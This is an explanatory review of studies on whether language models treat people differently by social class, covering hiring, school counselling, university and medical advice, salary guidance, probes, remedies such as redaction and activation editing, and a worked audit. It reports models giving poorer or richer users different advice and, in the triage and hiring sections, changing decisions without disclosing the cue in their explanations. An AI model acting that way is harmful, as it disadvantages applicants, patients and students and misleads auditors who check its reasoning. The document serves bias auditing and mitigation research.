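*Beyond Outcome Gaps* describes simulated hiring committees made up of several copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Qwen-3.5-flash. Candidates from top universities scored between 0.14 and 0.32 points higher than otherwise identical candidates from low-ranking ones, but the committees hired them only one or two percentage points more often. The committees were lenient, hiring about 93% of candidates in one set of runs, so a slightly lower score seldom led to rejection.

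A stricter employer could turn the same difference in scores into a much larger advantage. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and graduates of top universities score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than other candidates. If 92.5% of the other candidates pass the employer's cutoff, 95.9% of these graduates do, so they are barely more likely to get a job. If only 5% of the others pass, 8.9% of these graduates do, so they are nearly twice as likely to get one.

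An irrelevant detail can matter even more when a model chooses between two equal candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of CVs with the same qualifications and let them decline to choose. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not reliably decline. The CVs differed in cues to race and gender, so the experiment can't show whether class would decide such ties. The Chilean study can't either, because its models scored each applicant separately. A surname that doesn't raise an applicant's score might still decide which of two equally good applicants gets a job.

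## Do language models advise users differently when they show signs of class?

Language models often change their advice when a prompt states that someone is poor or rich. In ordinary conversations that don't state this, the average differences between groups of users are small, although two people can get very different answers to the same question. Some differences help the user, since a student with no money needs to know about grants and a rich one doesn't.

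### A school counsellor's expectations

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked six models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, two versions of DeepSeek v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5. The models answered multiple-choice questions about American pupils, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 4. In graduation planning, for example, the answers to one question ranged from a job in the service industry (1) to a professional career (4), and two other questions were about the pupil's potential and chance of success.

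The researchers collected 243,000 answers to cases that differed only in the student's label. In the simplest version, they gave the model only the label and the decision to make. The table shows how far the scores for low-income and affluent students in that version differed from the scores for "a student".

| Decision | Low-income student | Affluent student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | −0.59 | +0.39 | 0.98 |
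| College counselling | −0.42 | +0.47 | 0.89 |

Each average comes from 180 answers. An average would fall by 0.59 if 59 of every 100 answers moved down by one option.

Working-class students received scores similar to those of low-income students. The models also predicted that poorer parents would be less involved with the school, and they recommended advanced courses more often for affluent students. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest differences between classes. GPT-5.2 was the least biased overall, and "working-class" was the only label that made a statistically clear difference to its average scores. The gaps shrank when the descriptions included grades and attendance.

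The wording of a disadvantage matters too. "First-generation" students did slightly better overall than "a student", and the models predicted that their parents would be more engaged. Adamczyk and colleagues treat this label as an immigrant background, but in American schools it usually means that a student's parents didn't go to college. If the models used that meaning, they favoured students with one sign of a poor background and penalised those with another. This would resemble the college admissions results, in which models favoured applicants who stated a disadvantage and slightly penalised those from poor ZIP codes.

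The published averages combine questions about a student's likely success with questions about which college a counsellor should recommend. Lower scores for poorer students could be defended as accurate forecasts, on the grounds that these students are less likely to reach professional careers. That defence is reasonable for questions about likely success but weak for questions about recommendations. Even an accurate forecast can do harm when it guides a recommendation, since a student whose counsellor expects little may never hear about a demanding course.

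Models can look much fairer when someone asks them outright to choose between the classes. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether to hire an upper-class or a working-class person based on first impressions of their clothes. Human reviewers judged 25% of the answers about lifestyle to be biased, but only 2% of those about education and skills. Many models refused to choose or objected to the question. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products. The comparison with the counselling study is loose because most of the models differ. Still, a request to pick a class is easier to recognise as a test of prejudice than a request to rate one low-income student, so an auditor who used only the first kind of question could easily miss the gaps that appear with the second.

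### University suggestions

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) sent language models requests for advice from imaginary final-year undergraduates who wanted to take a master's degree. Each request gave the student's gender, one of 40 nationalities and a high-, moderate- or low-class financial background, then asked for three universities "where I have a good chance of acceptance".

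The researchers measured the prestige of each suggestion by its place in the QS world rankings:

reputation = (1200 − rank) / 1199

A university ranked first scores 1, and one that is unranked or below 1200th scores 0.

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

A score of 0.96 is equivalent to a rank of about 44th, and 0.57 to about 514th. The 0.57 is an average, so Mistral may have suggested a mix of famous and unranked universities to poorer students, rather than ones ranked near 514th.

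All three models are small, and newer or larger ones may behave differently. The basic request also contained no grades, so class was one of the few clues the models had. It's reasonable for a model to respond to that clue, because someone who mentions a lack of money when asking about universities probably wants the answer to take cost into account. But the question was about the chance of acceptance, and a low income doesn't by itself make a student less able.

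Shailya and colleagues also tried to measure whether the suggestions were within the student's reach, using

accessibility = e^(−*λd*)

where *d* is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the two countries and *λ* is larger for poorer students. The results are hard to trust. For high-class students *λ* is 0.0001, so even a university on the opposite side of the world, 20,000 km away, should score 0.135. Gemma's average was 0.125, which the formula can't produce. Distance is a weak measure of cost anyway, because a scholarship abroad can be cheaper than fees at home.

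### Medical advice

Language models sometimes give poorer people more cautious medical advice. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to three models. The patient had had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can indicate dangerous pressure inside the skull and need urgent assessment. Wong added a sentence about the patient's circumstances and ran each version 30 times.

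Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room 23% of the time for a patient in "one of the nicer postcodes" and 73% of the time for one in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 63% of the time for a patient with private insurance through a job in finance and every time for an uninsured patient. GPT-5.4-mini's rates varied less, from 87% to 100%. Its lowest rate was for a patient who worked two jobs and had no insurance, so its results show no clear preference by class.

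Gemini's severity ratings stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. The models may send poorer patients to the emergency room more often because they associate poverty with difficulty in seeing a specialist. American emergency rooms have to treat people who can't pay, so sending an uninsured patient there may be sensible. Wong accepts this but points out that it doesn't justify sending the richer patient there so seldom, because the symptoms are urgent for everyone. The poorer patient may also face a large bill.

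Wong then replaced the stated circumstances with only a ZIP code, using six pairs of richer and poorer areas. Gemini recommended the emergency room for 75% of patients from the poorer areas and 64% from the richer ones, and the rate was higher for the poorer area in every pair. The other two models showed no reliable difference. None of Gemini's explanations mentioned the ZIP code, income or access to care, so a patient who read one couldn't have known that her address had affected the advice. The areas may also differ in racial make-up and population density, so Gemini may not have been responding to class alone.

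Other medical studies vary income or education more directly, and their results are mixed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with different labels on the patients. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients with labels such as "homeless".

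These experiments mostly show inconsistency, but a Chinese one also had expert diagnoses for comparison. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that the widest difference came in a case of anxiety or panic attacks. Qwen included the experts' preferred diagnosis among its top three 98% of the time when the patient had little education, but only 31% when the patient was highly educated.

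### Advice after an ordinary conversation

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't state their class, but they may hint at it earlier in the conversation. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested the effect of such hints in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and people who had also answered questions about themselves.

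The researchers added one more question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and what salary to ask for. A salary question, for example, included the job, the employer, the city and the user's qualifications, so the right answer shouldn't have depended on anything earlier in the conversation.

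The researchers tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. In some areas, the models gave detectably different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. This doesn't establish that the effect was large, because a statistical test can detect very small differences across thousands of conversations. For the medical and legal areas, the researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence can change the answer. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400.

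The paper's title attributes the changes to the way people talk, but the experiment used whole conversations, so it can't separate style from content. The models could have been responding to a user's dialect, the subject she asked about or a direct statement of her age. Kearney and colleagues had data on users' education and employment status but not their income, and their main findings concern ethnicity, gender and age.

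Style alone may be a weak clue to class. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts from forums on subjects such as poverty and frugality with posts from forums on subjects such as golf and sailing. On a standard scale of reading difficulty, the posts scored 7.04 and 7.18 respectively, a difference of about a seventh of a school year. The study inferred class from the forums, so it may have misclassified some writers. Four models asked to continue the posts adapted their style only slightly. But when the request stated the writer's status, all four exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than the poorer group did and longer words than the richer one.

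### Group averages and individual conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the work on PRISM and asked how large the differences were. They added a second collection, the Community Alignment Dataset, with 26,521 English conversations from people in India and the United States. For each area of advice, they put 50 of Kearney and colleagues' questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B after every conversation. They then averaged the 50 answers to get a single result for each conversation, such as a recommended salary.

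Many groups got significantly different advice, but the differences were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. In the other areas, the groups furthest apart differed on no more than about two or three questions in 50.

The $342 figure is an average across traits that include age, ethnicity, religion and region, so it doesn't measure a gap between social classes. Only education and, in PRISM, employment status were closely related to class, and education was among the traits that made the least difference. Neither collection recorded income or wealth. Participants also signed up through data-labelling platforms, which probably attract few very rich people.

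Comparing $342 with $20,000 also exaggerates the contrast, because one is a difference between averages and the other a difference between two extreme conversations. A better comparison takes pairs of PRISM users and asks how much Gemma's recommended salaries differed, depending on whether the two shared a group and a topic:

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
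| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two users in the same group who discussed the same topic got salaries nearly $1,500 apart. Being in different groups added at most $25 to that gap, and discussing different topics added between $173 and $194, so most of the variation came from something else. One reason may be that PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics, so a chat about backpacking could count as the same topic as one about private jets.

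### Luxury travel and job hunting

To find out what drove the differences, Neplenbroek and colleagues used a linear regression to predict each conversation's result. Its features included the topic, the user's demographic traits, emotion, politeness, readability and the kinds of words in the conversation. Many of these overlap, so the researchers used a method called ElasticNet, which chooses the weights *βⱼ* that minimise

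Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² + *λ*₁ Σ |*βⱼ*| + *λ*₂ Σ *βⱼ*²

The first term penalises errors, the differences between the actual results *yᵢ* and the predictions *ŷᵢ*. The other two penalise large weights, so a feature that adds little to the prediction gets a weight at or near zero. The researchers set the strength of the penalties by fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

Topics were generally the strongest predictors. The Community Alignment Dataset has 560 standard opening prompts, which describe topics much more precisely than PRISM does, and with this dataset the regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's recommended salaries. Earlier talk of luxury travel predicted a higher recommended salary, while talk of job hunting or budget travel predicted a lower one. Users who had discussed luxuries were less likely to hear that they qualified for benefits, and those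 who had discussed job hunting were more likely to.

A user who asks about cheap hotels and then about a job offer may get a lower salary figure than one who first asked about five-star hotels, even if the second user was planning a holiday for her boss. This could happen without the model inferring anyone's class, perhaps because talk of luxury makes large numbers more likely to come next. But if poorer people ask about budgets more often, they will still tend to get the lower figures.

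In PRISM, where people could choose what to talk about, some topics varied with background. Better-educated users talked more about travel. Younger users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations.

#### How much do topics stand in for groups?

The researchers also ran the regressions without topics. If topics stand in for groups, leaving them out should increase the weights on the demographic traits, just as deleting class from an employer's model can increase the weight on postcode. Putting topics back reduced the demographic weights by 15% on average. So topics explain part of the group differences, but most of the demographic traits' already small influence remains.

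Even the 15% estimate may be too high. Averaging the results for each collection separately gives a reduction of about 9% for PRISM and 21% for the Community Alignment Dataset. But researchers assigned the opening prompts to most users in the second collection, and a model can't infer much about a user from a topic assigned at random. Some of the 21% may instead reflect the way the regression shrinks weights when it has more features, or prompts that differed between India and the United States. The 9% from PRISM is probably the better guide to how far topics act as proxies.

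### Can a model tell who it is talking to?

A model could also change its advice because it has inferred the user's background. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this by asking a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the traits of PRISM users from their conversations. It chose among three education levels and was right 33% of the time, no better than chance. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 60% of the time. Kimi did better than that strategy only for gender and English proficiency.

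But a model might hold information that it doesn't state when asked. The researchers therefore trained linear probes on Llama and Gemma. As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe calculates a score for each group *k*,

*sₖ* = *wₖ* · *h* + *bₖ*

and guesses the group with the highest score. Training finds the weights *wₖ* and *bₖ* that best match the users' own answers. If the probe then works on conversations it hasn't seen, the numbers contain information about the group.

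The probes usually beat simple guessing in the later layers, but not by much. On a measure where 100 is perfect, the best scored about 40 when distinguishing all the groups in the data and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size. They did not beat simple guessing on the full set of education levels in PRISM.

Yida Chen and colleagues had got much better results in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of a version of Llama 2 with high accuracy. However, the conversations came from a language model instructed to portray particular kinds of user. A rich user invented this way is likely to mention obvious signs of wealth, such as a yacht, that a real one may not bring up when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

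The two results are therefore compatible. Models can represent class when the signs are obvious, as with elite surnames, but one ordinary conversation seldom contains such signs. A long chat history could contain many more signs, and weak ones can add up.

Like the tests of lenders' inputs, a probe can show that information about class is present but not that the model uses it, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

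### When does tailoring help?

The user's class should make no difference to the answers to some questions. The going rate for a job doesn't depend on whether the applicant stays in hostels, so recommending a lower salary can only hurt her. University advice is harder to judge, because money affects which choices are realistic.

Dana, a hypothetical student with excellent grades, tells a model that her parents earn very little and asks where to apply. A famous university charges $80,000 a year but gives admitted students from families like hers a scholarship worth $76,000. A local college charges $20,000 and would give her $8,000. She would therefore pay $4,000 a year at the famous university and $12,000 at the local one.

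If the model suggests only the local college because Dana is poor, she misses the famous university, which is more prestigious and, with a scholarship, cheaper. Ignoring her income wouldn't help much, because the model might list the university at its full price of $80,000 and she would rule it out herself. A useful answer mentions both places, the scholarship, its deadline and her chance of getting in. If the scholarship is open only to citizens and Dana isn't one, the model should say so, and recommending the local college is then good advice.

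Shailya and colleagues similarly object that models filter out top universities for poorer students even though scholarships are available. But their reputation scores don't measure whether a given student could have won a scholarship, so they can't distinguish bad advice from realistic advice.

The effects of a wrong guess about the user also matter. Suppose Dana never mentioned money, and the model guessed that she was poor because she had asked for cheap recipes. If she is rich, a sentence about scholarships wastes a few seconds of her time, but leaving out the famous university could keep her from getting a place there, and she wouldn't know it was missing.

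Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, had GPT-4o estimate the finances of imaginary Indians before and after giving them advice. In one set of cases, it estimated average wealth at about 204,000 rupees for people with a college education and 52,000 for those with none. The difference is plausible as an average, but advice based on it would not suit a graduate in debt or a shopkeeper with savings. A model that lacks this information can ask the user for it.

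Asking about money may not remove every assumption, though. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, had five models recommend ten restaurants from a list of 100 real ones to users with different incomes. Customers spent more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants suggested to the richest users as at those suggested to the poorest. When every user had the same budget, high enough to cover nearly all the restaurants, those suggested to the richest users still cost $13.30 more per visit.

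The researchers regard the remaining gap as bias, because the users could all afford the same places. The models might still be right about what people with different incomes usually like. But someone on a low income who has saved up for a birthday dinner probably doesn't want a recommendation based on what low-income people usually like.

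## What reduces the effect of class cues in language models?

An organisation that uses a language model can delete class cues from the text, tell the model to ignore them, give it better evidence or change its internal calculations. Deleting cues and changing internal calculations have mostly been tested for race or gender, so how well these methods would work for class is partly guesswork.

### Deleting the cues

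Some public employers remove names, gender and nationality from CVs before anyone assesses them. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much a language model can still infer from what remains. They wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One version had no ethnic cues, and the others included interests and community work that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier research had found that languages were the strongest ethnic cue.

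Nine open-weight models identified the applicant's background correctly about 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were obvious, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

Even so, the background hardly affected their scores. Chen and Xiao put any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants at less than 0.13 points out of 100, so further redaction would have had almost nothing to correct. Similarly, elite surnames had little effect on detailed applications in the Chilean test.

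Words that a redactor would not think to remove can also reveal a trait. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by language models, after anonymising them and making the wording gender-neutral. The neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) was still a consistent sign of a CV written for a woman. Differences between CVs for German and Turkish applicants were much weaker, so a redaction method that works for one trait may fail for another.

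To remove class cues from CVs, an employer might have to delete schools, hobbies, voluntary work and a summer job at a family friend's bank. That could remove useful evidence and penalise the applicants who lose the most text. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two copies of a CV, the models tended to pick the copy with an "additional information" section, even if the section contained no ethnic cues. An employer that deletes such a section should therefore delete it for everyone.

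### Telling the model to ignore them

The most direct test of whether instructions reduce the effect of class cues is *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026). They described two people through cues such as summers in the Hamptons or shopping at discount stores, then asked a question that the text didn't answer, so the correct response was "unknown". Paid annotators had confirmed which group each cue suggested.

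The bias score is

bias = *g*(2*s* − 1)

where *g* is the share of questions on which the model guesses and *s* is the share of those guesses that fit the stereotype. A model that guesses 70% of the time and follows the stereotype in 81% of its guesses scores 0.43. That was the average for class across eight open-weight models. When the question stated each person's class, the average was only 0.03. Some of the cues, such as being homeless, come close to stating class too, so the models may have learned to be careful with the labels more than with the stereotypes.

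An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the average bias across all six traits in the study from 0.31 to 0.13. For class, it left a bias of 0.20 in Llama 3.1 8B but almost none in Qwen3-32B. Five worked examples did better, reducing the average class bias to 0.04. Asking the models to reason step by step left that average at about 0.20.

These results probably overstate how well the instruction and the examples work. The examples came from the same set of questions, and the instruction also told the models to answer "unknown" if they lacked information. An employer scoring CVs needs a number for each applicant, so "unknown" isn't much help.

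Instructions have been less reliable in simulated hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-discrimination instructions using CVs that differed in cues to race or gender. In simple tests, the instructions kept gaps between groups small. When they added details such as the company's name, location and culture, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

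Asking three commercial models to explain their reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned with a prompt to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's race or gender changed, without ever mentioning either trait in its reasoning. An employer who checks a model's explanations for class bias could miss it in the same way.

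### Giving the model better evidence

In the school-counselling study, Adamczyk and colleagues found that more precise information about a pupil reduced the effect of class labels. When the model had only a label, its scores for pupils described by class differed from its scores for "a student" by 0.31 points on average, ignoring direction. When it also had average grades and attendance, the difference fell to 0.08.

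Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models use group associations to fill gaps in the information. A simple version of this idea is

rating = *w* × individual evidence + (1 − *w*) × group average

If a model associates two groups with averages *D* points apart, pupils from each group with the same individual evidence will receive ratings (1 − *w*)*D* apart, where *w* is the weight given to that evidence. With no individual evidence, *w* is 0 and the whole gap remains. A fall in the gap from 0.31 to 0.08 would correspond to a *w* of about 0.74.

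Part of the fall in the effect of class cues may come from the wording of the descriptions. The study's example of a description with average grades also includes teachers' view that the pupil is average. This nearly answers a question about the pupil's potential, which leaves less room for class to affect the model's answer.

Concrete evidence didn't always help. Even with grades and attendance, DeepSeek Reasoner scored labelled pupils 0.29 points above "a student" on average. On questions about whether poor results were due to lack of effort, vague praise made the models blame working-class pupils more than "a student", by 0.23 points. Average grades and attendance reversed this, making the models more sympathetic to working-class pupils by 0.29 points.

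Evidence can also reflect the effects of class. A pupil with a long bus journey may have worse attendance, and one with a tutor may have better grades. A model that relies entirely on those records can still rate poorer pupils lower, even if it ignores the label "low-income". Adding evidence mainly reduces unsupported guesses about individuals. It doesn't settle which effects of class should count, which was also the problem with choosing fair routes in a causal graph.

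### Changing the model's internal calculations

An organisation that runs an open-weight model can edit the lists of numbers that the model's layers calculate as it reads, which probes only measure. The difference between two groups often lies largely along one direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Karvonen and Marks neutralised such directions for race and gender, using this procedure at each layer:

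1. They ran the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups and averaged the lists for each group, giving *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave the direction *u*.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model read a new CV, they moved its list *v* to the midpoint along that direction:

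*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose each list has two numbers with a usual spread of 1. The average is (6, 8) for rich applicants and (3, 4) for poor ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The rich average lies 10 units along *u* and the poor average lies 5, so the midpoint is 7.5.

Two CVs that differ only in their hobbies produce the lists (10, 5) and (7, 1). They also lie 10 and 5 units along *u*, so the edit moves each by 2.5 units. Both become (8.5, 3), and the later layers can't distinguish them. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and the two CVs would probably also differ in other directions, so some information about class could remain, as it does when a lender deletes one proxy and keeps the rest.

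In the hiring tests, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only cue to race was membership in the alumni group of a historically Black or mostly White college. The researchers had found the direction using other cues, such as names, so one edit could work on cues they hadn't used.

That is encouraging for class, which has many cues, but class may not have a single direction. The same person can rank differently on wealth, education and taste, so an edit based on wealth might not remove the effect of accent or hobbies. Attending an elite university is also evidence of ability, so the edit might remove information that the employer wants.

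The side effects were modest. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. But setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

#### Editing cues out of a conversation

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to film recommendations. They compared chats containing cues to race, gender or age with matched chats containing neutral remarks, and averaged the differences in the model's internal numbers to find a direction for each trait. They then changed the model's list *h* to

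*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

where *v* is the direction and *α* the strength of the edit. An *α* of 1 deletes that part of the list. Their largest effects came with an *α* of 5, which would turn a value of 10 along that direction into −40, so the edit went far beyond deletion.

On Qwen3-8B, the edits shifted recommendations away from the stereotyped ones 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. The highest ratio is a little misleading because it comes from a test in which the instruction had almost no effect and the edit had a small one. On Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes shifted recommendations slightly toward the stereotyped ones.

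The edits also affected traits they weren't meant to change. In chats with cues about the user's race and age, removing Qwen's direction for race reduced the share of films associated with the user's race by 13 percentage points and the share associated with the user's age by 10. The edits also lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points.

Yan and colleagues point out that some adaptation is useful, such as recommending suitable films to a child. A model that could no longer represent poverty might stop telling Dana, the student from a poor family, about scholarships. The method seems better suited to scoring job applicants than to advising users, who may want the model to consider their budget.

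### Can an audit tell whether a remedy worked?

A remedy can pass a test that uses one kind of cue and fail a test that uses another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They indicated the user's race or gender through names, earlier conversations or explicit statements, and also used dialect to indicate race. For each question, they measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue.

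For race, different kinds of cue for the same group produced changes with an average correlation of 0.66, while the same kind of cue for Black and White users produced changes with a correlation of 0.98. So the kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others suggested a bias against them.

Part of the 0.98 may come from simply adding text to the prompt, since telling a model any user's name can change its answers. An auditor therefore needs to test a neutral cue of the same kind as well as a prompt with no cue.

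The form of the question may matter too. Earlier work on charitable aid found that models favoured minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested for this reversal in five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names as cues. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

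Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest effect of the race or ethnicity suggested by a name, though chance could explain the difference. When the models ranked identical applications under different names, they gave every candidate the same rank, but they usually identified the task as a test of fairness, so the result can't show how they would rank real applications.

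When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between CVs, the selection ratio was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination against minority applicants. When they allowed ties, most models rated nearly every pair as tied. Chen and Xiao regard the ratio as an artefact, partly because the models tended to pick whichever CV came first. But an employer with one interview left can't accept a tie. If the employer will force the model to choose, the audit should too, and it should present each pair in both orders.

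The choice of model and settings can affect results more than a patient's race or sex does. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models in their larger study. Across configurations, the share of responses giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, a much wider spread than any they found between patients of different races or sexes. They recommend that organisations audit each configuration they use separately. They also recommend testing several names per group, because one apparent difference in their first study came from a single name.

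#### When the model changes

An audit can go out of date without the organisation changing anything. Within a year of Facchini's first audit, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service used to test it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its premium for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth.

If an investor had added an instruction to ignore universities during that year and then compared the two dates, they might have attributed the whole fall to the instruction. Testing the model with and without the instruction on the same day would avoid that mistake.

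Facchini found that providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes and failed to give the promised notice in both cases he could check. New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends that audits be repeated whenever the model changes and that providers identify the exact version in every response. An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids changes by a provider, but it still has to repeat the audit if it changes the model or settings itself.

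### A worked audit for class

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score CVs and interviews the top 10% of applicants. It wants to know whether the instruction "ignore signs of social background" works. It could run this audit:

1. **Cues.** The employer tests hobbies, secondary schools and surnames separately, with at least five upper-class and five working-class examples of each. It first asks people who aren't involved in the audit which class each example suggests.
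2. **Controls.** It takes 2,400 past CVs, removes the existing class cues and makes an upper-class, a working-class and a neutral version of each for every kind of cue. Everything else stays the same, including the university. It scores every version with and without the instruction on the same day, using the same model and settings as in real hiring.
3. **Outcome.** It sets the cutoff so that 10% of the neutral versions get an interview, then compares the interview rates of the upper-class and working-class versions.
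4. **Smallest effect that matters.** Before seeing any results, it decides that a gap of 2 percentage points is too large. With 2,500 applicants from each class, that would mean 50 fewer interviews for one group.

The audit also needs enough CVs to rule out a gap of that size. If the two versions of a CV lead to different decisions for a share *f* of the *n* CVs, the 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly

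1.96 × √(*f*/*n*)

If *f* is 6%, 500 CVs give a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so an estimate of zero wouldn't rule out a gap of 2 points. With 2,400 CVs, the margin is about 1 point.

The employer should also score some unchanged CVs twice, because a model can give different answers to the same CV. If 4% of decisions change between the two runs, chance probably accounts for most of the 6%. To test its analysis, the employer could raise the scores of some upper-class versions until the gap is 3 points and see whether the analysis detects the change.

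An instruction could also remove the gap between classes by making the model give everyone the same score, such as seven out of ten, which would make the scores useless. The employer should therefore check that adding a relevant qualification to some CVs still raises their scores.

Suppose the audit finds these gaps in favour of the upper-class versions, each with a margin of error of 1 point:

| Cue | Gap without the instruction | Gap with the instruction |
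|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| Secondary school | 5 points | 3 points |
| Surname | 0 points | 0 points |

The instruction works for hobbies, because even the top of the range, 1.5 points, is below the limit. It isn't enough for schools, where the true gap could be 2 to 4 points. The surname test can't show whether the instruction works, since there was no gap for it to reduce.

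The employer could now repeat the school part of the audit with the names of secondary schools deleted from the CVs, or with each applicant's result on a work test added. If it were auditing a chatbot that advises users, it would also have to keep the topic of conversation the same in every version, because Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics predicted advice better than users' backgrounds did.
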